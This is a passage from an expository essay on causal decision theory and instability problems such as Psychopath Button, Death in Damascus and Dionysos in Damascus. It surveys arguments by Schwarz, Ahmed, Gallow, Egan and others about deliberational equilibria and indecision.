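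Call Paul's button A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is no evidence of being one, and it costs a small fee. As Schwarz reports the argument, it has three steps:

1. In a choice between B and doing nothing, everyone agrees that Paul should press B.
2. In a choice between A and B, A is better by the amount of the fee whether or not he is a psychopath. This has the form of Newcomb's Problem, so under CDT he should press A.
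3. If A is better than B and B is better than doing nothing, A is better than doing nothing. That is the choice in Psychopath Button.

Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A is not the same in the different problems, because Paul's beliefs about himself depend on which options he has. He sets the fee at one unit, so that pressing B is worth −91 to a psychopath and 9 to anyone else. The values at the end of deliberation are then as follows:

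| Available options | Credence that he is a psychopath | Press A | Press B | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B or nothing | near 0 | – | about 9 | 0 |
| A or B | near 1 | about −90 | about −91 | – |
| A or nothing | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A, B or nothing | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Paul's preferences are transitive at any given credence. Below 0.09 he ranks A above B and B above doing nothing, and above 0.1 he ranks doing nothing above A and A above B. Ahmed's argument combines one comparison from each range. When all three options are available, Schwarz's answer (last row) is that Paul should again be 10 per cent inclined to press A and 90 per cent inclined to do nothing, with no inclination towards B.

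The choice between A and B is itself odd. The psychopaths will die either way, so it is unclear why reluctance to pay the fee would indicate psychopathy. Schwarz can make sense of this only by assuming that psychopaths tend to follow CDT.

Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts Ahmed's inference but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that because pressing A is irrational, taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem must be irrational too. He develops the argument for a case with boxes and a firebomb, then extends it to buttons. He concedes in a footnote that an agent persuaded that he will take the first option (pressing A) must rank the third (doing nothing) above the second (pressing B). Noonan answers that this agent can still use the original argument for preferring B. But under CDT that argument requires the agent to have a low credence that he is a psychopath, which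 he no longer has. Noonan's inference therefore has no force against a causal decision theorist whose credences respond to her deliberation.

### Indifferent, yet 90 per cent confident

Ahmed also objects to Arntzenius's account of the case. He asks how Paul can be 90 per cent confident that he will do nothing if he is indifferent between pressing and doing nothing. An agent who predicts his own behaviour in this way seems to have given up his agency.

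Schwarz is not very worried. He draws a comparison with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally appealing stacks of hay. An agent in that position can resolve to take one stack and be confident that she will, while remaining indifferent between them.

The agent with the hay is confident because she has made a decision, and the decision leaves the two stacks equally good. Paul's confidence, by contrast, must come from something other than a decision, because if he resolved to do nothing, pressing would become worth 10 and he would no longer be indifferent.

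Schwarz's further suggestion, that indecision involves a kind of "reduced agency", does more to answer the objection. Paul cannot rationally decide for either act, so the chancy process that Schwarz places below conscious reasoning determines what he does. This accepts part of what Ahmed objects to, but only for problems in which reasons cannot settle what to do. Arntzenius cannot adopt the suggestion, or its explanation of where Paul's confidence comes from, because on his account indecision is only a matter of credences.

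### Is this still causal decision theory?

According to Schwarz, Ahmed presents this kind of response as an alternative to CDT, and claims that standard CDT recommends pressing. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz complains that other writers do the same. They take "orthodox CDT" to be the view that an agent should maximise expected utility calculated from the credences she had before deliberating. That view allows her to choose an act even if she knows, when choosing, that another is guaranteed to be better. Schwarz suggests calling it "strawman CDT", and knows of no one who has defended it.

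Dmitri Gallow answered in the comments in October 2021. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (2020), he had written that, on the orthodox view, agents should ignore what an act would tell them about factors outside their control. In the comment he adds that this view favours no particular stage of deliberation and counts an option as permissible at a time if and only if it maximises utility at that time. The deliberational version instead judges options by their utility in equilibrium, even for an agent who is not in equilibrium. Gallow cites Armendt as a defender of the orthodox view and says he has also heard people defend the pre-deliberation version in conversation.

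Schwarz accepted this description but added that what is permissible at a time matters in practice only if that is the time of choice. If someone has to choose between two acts tomorrow and will find out tonight which is better, both may be permissible today, but only the better one will be permissible when she chooses. On his definition, orthodox CDT permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected utility when deliberation ends.

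Egan's argument works only if CDT endorses pressing by an agent who confidently expects pressing to cause the worse outcome. Gallow's and Schwarz's formulations differ, but on both, such an agent should not press. Pressing is best only for an agent who still thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and that agent does not expect the worse outcome. Egan's objection works against the pre-deliberation version of CDT, but few causal decision theorists seem to hold that version.

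### How much of the intuition remains

Egan's intuition is that Paul should not press, which is stronger than the claim that he should not decide to press. Schwarz's reply establishes only the weaker claim. On his account, Paul remains undecided, with a 10 per cent inclination to press, and if he ends up pressing, he has made no mistake.

The gap narrows as the possible loss grows. In Schwarz's version, Paul's equilibrium inclination to press is the possible gain divided by the gain plus the loss. If dying had a utility of −9,990 instead of −90, he would be only 0.1 per cent inclined to press. Someone who very strongly prefers to live would almost certainly do nothing, though he would never be rationally required to.

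Murder Lesion is harder to accommodate. Mary has as much to gain as to lose, and with the credences used above she ends up more inclined to shoot than not. That may be tolerable, since some people don't share Egan's intuition about this case.

One of Egan's further examples is more awkward. An infallible oracle has predicted that a rabid dog will bite you. Egan thinks you should obviously get vaccinated rather than poison your neighbours' dogs in the hope of escaping the bite. Suppose a bite is worth −2 with the vaccine and −10 without it, and escaping is worth 0. If you expect to get vaccinated, you may well believe that poisoning the dogs would have worked, but if you expect to poison them, you know that it will fail. Let y be your inclination to poison them, and suppose this is also your credence that the plan would fail. Poisoning is then worth −10y and vaccination −2, so you are in equilibrium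 when you are 20 per cent inclined to poison the dogs. It is hard to see why a rational person should be drawn at all to a plan that she knows will fail if she tries it.

A defender of CDT can instead question the intuitions. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that rational agents should take into account their uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. He thinks this makes sense of people's apparently conflicting judgements about the Smoking Lesion and Psychopath Button, and that it favours CDT overall. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to arguments that, like Egan's, start with a verdict about what to choose and use it to justify claims about how to make decisions.

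Solomon attributes the intuition about Paul to risk aversion. His proposal uses a theory of Lara Buchak's, in which an option is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. For a risk-averse agent, this function might be the square of the probability. Solomon sets the utility of pressing at −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he is not. With credence 0.95 that he is not, the two methods give:

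- without risk aversion, −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95 = 45
- with risk aversion, −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25

Paul can never be more than 95 per cent confident that he is not a psychopath, so if he is risk-averse, he prefers to do nothing however inclined he is to press. He can therefore settle on doing nothing, which makes the problem stable. Without risk aversion, he would end up about 5 per cent inclined to press. Solomon leaves open whether risk aversion about utility itself is rational. If it is, causal decision theorists can build it into their theory and agree that Paul should not press, and if it isn't, they can dismiss the intuition that he should not press as a familiar kind of error.

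Solomon's result depends on the numbers. If Paul could be 96 per cent confident that he is not a psychopath, then even with the same risk aversion, pressing would be worth about 14 to him when he expected to do nothing, and the instability would return. In Schwarz's version, an agent who has decided to do nothing is certain that he is not a psychopath, so he sees no risk in pressing, which is worth 10 to him however risk-averse he is. Squaring the probabilities only reduces his equilibrium inclination to press from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

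## Cases where no choice and no indecision is stable, 2008 to today

In every problem so far that lacks a ratifiable act, some state of indecision is stable. Schwarz found a possible exception in 2008, several years before he argued that a rational agent should end deliberation undecided. In the blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, he applies CDT to the absentminded driver, who needs to take the second of two exits to get home but cannot tell which one she has reached. Getting home is worth 1, and taking the first exit or missing both is worth 0. If the driver decides to exit, she can be confident that she is at the first exit, because she would have made the same decision there and never reached the second. So she should continue. If she decides to continue, she may well be at the second exit, so she should exit.

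A coin seems to help. Suppose she exits on heads and continues on tails. She gets home if the coin lands tails at the first exit and heads at the second, and a fair coin gives her the best chance of this, 1/4. But once she has settled on tossing it, she would do better to continue without tossing. Schwarz assumes that she gives equal credence to heads and tails for the toss at the first exit, and that if it lands tails, she is equally likely to be at either exit now. Her credences are then:

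- 1/2 that she is at the first exit and the coin will land heads
- 1/4 that she is at the first exit and the coin will land tails
- 1/4 that she is at the second exit.

Continuing gets her home if she is at the first exit and the coin will land heads at the second, which has probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Tossing the coin is worth only 1/4. (The post has 1/2 instead of 3/8, a slip that does not affect the argument.) Yet if she decides to continue, she will drive past both exits, so any chance of leaving is an improvement. Schwarz finds that, whatever the bias of the coin she expects to toss, she would do better to exit or continue without tossing it.

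The result depends on how she divides her credence between heads and tails. On Schwarz's assumption, she thinks that if she is at the first exit, a fair coin has only a one in three chance of landing tails. Suppose she instead thinks the chance is the usual one half. Every trip includes the first exit and half of them include the second, so she might have credence 2/3 that she is at the first and 1/3 that she is at the second. Continuing and exiting are then worth 1/3 each, so she has no reason to give up the coin.

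### A coin that Death cannot predict

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) raises a similar difficulty without memory loss. Besides choosing a city himself, the man in Damascus can pay a small fee to let a coin toss decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will pay for the toss and, if he doesn't, which city he will end up in, but not how the coin will land. Suppose dying is worth −10, surviving is worth 0, and the fee is d. Under EDT the man should pay, because each city is worth about −10 conditional on his picking it, while the coin toss is worth −5 − d. Ahmed thinks paying is obviously the rational choice.

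CDT seems to rule out the coin. If q is the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo, going there is worth −10q and staying in Damascus is worth −10(1 − q). These two values always average −5, so at least one is −5 or higher. The coin is worth −5 − d whatever q is, so it is never the best option.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) use the case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* to argue against CDT and for their own theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different result. In their version, survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, so buying the coin is worth $499, while at least one of the cities is always worth $500 or more. They find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would refuse to buy the coin.

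In the undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends CDT by questioning Death's powers. If the man can randomise in his head, he has no reason to pay for a coin. If he cannot know how his own deliberation will turn out, it is unclear how Death could. Even a perfect simulation of his reasoning would end in the same even split between the cities. But this only shows that Death cannot rely on the man's reasoning alone. Whatever breaks the tie may seem random to him but still follow a pattern that Death knows, just as a computer's "random" numbers are predictable to anyone who has the program and its starting value.

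Schwarz replied to Ahmed in 2017, in a post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that Ahmed lets Death foresee the resolution of the man's indecision but not the coin toss, and he goes through all four combinations. The table gives the average results on the scale used above, assuming for now that a man who follows CDT stays undecided between the cities:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
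| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −5 | −5 − d |
| Only the coin toss | −5 | −10 |
| Only the resolution of indecision | −10 | −5 − d |
| Both | −10 | −10 |

EDT does better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case, and CDT does better in the first two.

Schwarz then argues that CDT does not recommend indecision in Ahmed's case. An undecided man can be sure that he will die, so going to either city looks better than staying undecided, and so does buying the toss. If he decides on a city, the other one looks better. If he is certain that he will buy the toss, he should think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo. CDT therefore permits none of these decisions and no state of indecision.

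Schwarz calls this "a little awkward" but also finds it intuitive. Suppose the man loses his arms if he tosses. If he is confident that he will toss, he can see that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that tossing seems rational because people assume that one of the options must be rational and that going to either city clearly is not.

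He adds that one could still rank states that are not equilibria by the expected utility of being in them, and that buying the toss would then come first. This would agree with Ahmed's verdict. But when the state is a decision, this measure is the same one EDT uses. A causal decision theorist who adopted it would have to explain why it counts here and not in Newcomb's Problem, perhaps by saying that it applies only when no state is an equilibrium.

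### When Death foresees how indecision is resolved

The difficulty arises even without the coin. In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz returns to the original two cities and supposes that Death can foresee where the man will go even if he remains undecided. An evenly undecided man is then certain to die, so his state is worth −10, not −5 (the post prints "5", without the minus sign). But he doesn't know where he will end up, so he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. If he were to decide on Aleppo, he would have a 50 per cent chance of survival. Each city is therefore worth −5 to him, which gives him a reason to abandon indecision.

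Leaning more towards one city does not help. If he is inclined to Aleppo to degree a, his state is still worth −10, while Aleppo is worth −10a and Damascus −10(1 − a). At least one of these is always better than −10. But the even split is an equilibrium in Skyrms's model, because the value of a state of indecision there is the average of the expected utilities of the acts. That average is only correct if the resulting act is independent of the prediction. Death does not have to be infallible either. If he foresees the resolution nine times out of ten, the even split is still worse than either city.

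According to Schwarz, every problem in Ahmed's 2014 book has an equilibrium even if the predictor can foresee how indecision is resolved. Psychopath Button, which has no predictor, may not always have one. In Schwarz's version, Paul ends up 10 per cent inclined to press, and both acts are worth 0. But suppose that being a psychopath also affects how his indecision is resolved, so that he will press if and only if he is one. His indecision is then worth 0.1 × (−90) = −9, and he would do better to decide against pressing. But if he decides against it, pressing is worth 10. So Schwarz's reply to Egan requires that psychopathy affect only Paul's inclinations, not how his indecision is resolved.

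Schwarz makes the problem more vivid by supposing that Death correctly predicts straight decisions 60 per cent of the time and always correctly predicts how indecision will be resolved. Deciding on either city gives the man a 40 per cent chance of survival, and staying undecided gives him none. But whichever city he decides on, he will think that the other would have given him a 60 per cent chance. Schwarz is "not sure" what the man should do, but is tempted to say that he should pick either city, since the reason against his choice would have counted equally against the other.

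The difficulty can arise even on Arntzenius's view that indecision is only a matter of credences, which leaves no process of resolving indecision for Death to foresee, if being uncertain has bad consequences of its own. Schwarz gives a case in which Death again predicts straight decisions with 60 per cent accuracy, and Death's sister will strike the man down at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. It seems that he should just pick a city, but neither choice is ratifiable.

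### Dionysos in Damascus

Schwarz's next example has a ratifiable act, but that act is dreadful. The man can now go to Homs as well as Aleppo or Damascus. The god Dionysos has probably predicted where the man will go, even if he gets there through indecision. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will wait there to involve the man in a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. In Homs, another god will torture the man whatever Dionysos predicted.

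| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is ratifiable because, if the man decides on it, he should expect the gas, and torture at −20 is better than death at −25. Aleppo and Damascus are not ratifiable, because deciding on either makes the other look better by one unit.

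Homs looks best only to someone who already expects to go there. Let h be the man's credence that Dionysos predicted Homs, and let him divide the rest evenly. Then:

- Aleppo and Damascus are each worth −0.5(1 − h) − 25h = −0.5 − 24.5h.
- Homs is worth −10(1 − h) − 20h = −10 − 10h.

Aleppo and Damascus are better than Homs as long as 14.5h is less than 9.5, or h is below about 0.655. A man who starts with equal credence in the three predictions values Aleppo and Damascus at about −8.7 each and Homs at about −13.3.

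Schwarz thinks that deciding on Homs is the only equilibrium, though he is not sure. He is more confident that no state of indecision is stable if the man is less than 60 per cent inclined to Homs. This second claim needs the further assumption that a rational agent is inclined only to acts that tie for best. Suppose Dionysos is infallible, and the man is 10 per cent inclined to Homs and 45 per cent to each of the other cities. His state is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−20) = −2.9. Going straight to Aleppo or Damascus is worth −2.95, and going to Homs −11. No act is better than his present state, so the state is stable by Schwarz's definition. The further assumption excludes it, and seems reasonable, since the man has no reason to lean towards a city that looks eight units worse than the others.

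Intuitively, it would be crazy to go to Homs, but Schwarz can imagine a defence like the one for taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. The man could say that Dionysos knew he was rational and has already prepared the gas, so his only real choice is between torture and death. He could add that an irrational man would have had better options, but that this gives him no reason to be irrational now.

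He considers five responses to problems without equilibria:

- The man is in a rational dilemma, and everything he could do is forbidden.
- Decision theory is silent, so nothing is forbidden and nothing is permitted.
- It is indeterminate what rationality permits.
- A backup rule selects among the states that are not equilibria.
- The man should first evaluate groups of options, or "disjunctions", and then choose within the best group that is ratifiable.

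The last of these, which Schwarz vaguely remembers from Sobel, would also change the verdict about Homs. The value of a group is the average of its members' expected utilities. Supposing that the man goes to Aleppo or Damascus, with equal credence in each, the group of those two cities is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10, so the group is ratifiable. Homs is ratifiable too, but is worth only −20 supposing that he goes there. The rule therefore eliminates Homs. No state of indecision between the remaining cities is stable, so the man may pick either. He may also pick either city in the original two-city problem, which would answer the question at the end of the textbook's discussion.

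Schwarz endorses none of the five. The rule about groups also conflicts with the defence of going to Homs, because its reason for choosing from the group is that the man would be in a better world if he did.

### Gallow's objection and rival rule

In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow denied that the problem lacks an equilibrium. Suppose we count remaining undecided as a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is:

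| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −10 |
| Remain undecided | −10 | −10 |

The fixed-point theorem that Arntzenius relies on guarantees an equilibrium however we define the options. Here the equilibrium gives probability one half to each city and zero to remaining undecided. But Gallow sees no difference between being in that equilibrium and being undecided. Deliberational CDT would then both require the man to end up undecided and forbid it. Gallow concludes that defenders of the theory should not treat indecision as an option.

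Schwarz accepted this conclusion but rejected the charge of contradiction. Any account on which indecision can be a solution must consider that being undecided may have disadvantages, because someone punishes it or because a predictor can foresee how it ends. Gallow's even split is an equilibrium only if its value is the average of the values of the two cities, and that average leaves out these disadvantages. If we include them, the theory does not recommend the even split, so there is no contradiction.

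Gallow's theorem and Schwarz's claim are compatible. Gallow proves that there are credences about what one will do on which no act looks better than the acts one might perform. Schwarz also requires that no act look better than the state of indecision, which the theorem does not guarantee. His requirement is hard to motivate if indecision is just a set of credences, but it makes sense if indecision is a state with effects of its own.

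Gallow's own theory avoids equilibria. In the paper on managing the news, Gallow proposes that an agent should suppose she chooses each act in turn, work out how much better it would make things than its alternative, and compare the results. In his version of Death in Damascus, Death is right 90 per cent of the time if the man stays in Damascus and 60 per cent if he goes to Aleppo, and survival is worth 10 units more than death. If the man chooses Damascus, he should expect to do 8 units worse than in Aleppo. If he chooses Aleppo, he should expect to do only 2 units worse than in Damascus. So he should go to Aleppo, whereas on the deliberational view he should end up 80 per cent inclined to go there. With three or more acts, the agent compares them in pairs and accepts the resulting preferences from strongest to weakest, dropping any that would complete a cycle.

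In Dionysos in Damascus, Gallow's rule favours Aleppo or Damascus. If the man goes to either, he can expect to do 9 units better than he would in Homs. If he goes to Homs, he can expect to do only 5 units better than he would in the other cities. Gallow then changes the two payoffs of −25 to −30. Going to Homs now does 10 units better than the alternatives, so the rule recommends it. Gallow accepts this verdict because he thinks rational choice is about making the world better, even if the choice indicates that the world is terrible.

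The rule always gives advice and doesn't use the man's inclinations, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can foresee how he would resolve his indecision. But Gallow acknowledges that in unusual cases it recommends an act that does worse than some alternative in every state. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes both boxes because doing so is better whatever the predictor did. Schwarz replied only that he needed to think about the proposal.

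### Sequential problems and recent work

Schwarz's next post, *More troublesome sequential choices*, applies the same ideas to problems with two stages. In a case from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, an agent may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. A predictor has put $3 in each box she predicted the agent would not buy. Beforehand, the agent can pay $0.20 to avoid the whole offer. If the predictor cannot foresee how indecision is resolved, an agent who is evenly undecided between the boxes values each at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she should stay undecided and has no reason to pay to avoid the offer. If the predictor can foresee it, the undecided agent is certain to buy an empty box and lose $1, so she would do better to buy nothing. But if she decides to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. In this version no choice is stable, and neither is indecision, though Schwarz thinks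 that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box.

He also discusses a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2021). An agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a cycle. The predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next, and −$100 in the one before. Whether or not the agent expects to swap, swapping is better by $40, so an agent who follows CDT swaps and loses $60. An agent who follows EDT keeps the original box and breaks even.

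Schwarz claims that the first choice, between the three boxes, has no equilibrium, and he is inclined to say that no box is permitted and none forbidden. This is the closest he comes to adopting one of his five responses. But when he calculates the payoffs for that choice, he subtracts the fee for the swap and still gives the agent the contents of the box she gave up. If she gets the contents of the box she swapped for instead, an evenly undecided agent expects to lose $60, and she expects the same loss from each box. Her indecision is therefore stable, and the case does not support his claim.

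Schwarz's later post *The three pilots problem for CDT* discusses a problem in which three pilots vote on whether to continue their journey or divert. The problem has three equilibria, and Schwarz again suggests that rational agents must choose the best one, in which they almost certainly continue. By June 2026, none of his later posts on decision theory had returned to problems without an equilibrium.

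Solomon, whose appeal to risk aversion makes Psychopath Button stable for some agents, describes the causalist response to pure decision instability as "an open problem". Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, is more optimistic about a variant of Newcomb's Problem with an insurance bet, where he thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. He also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that the agent could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If Death worked this way, the man's deliberation might help determine where Death goes. He could then influence the states in the two columns of the original table, and CDT would need a different analysis of his choice.
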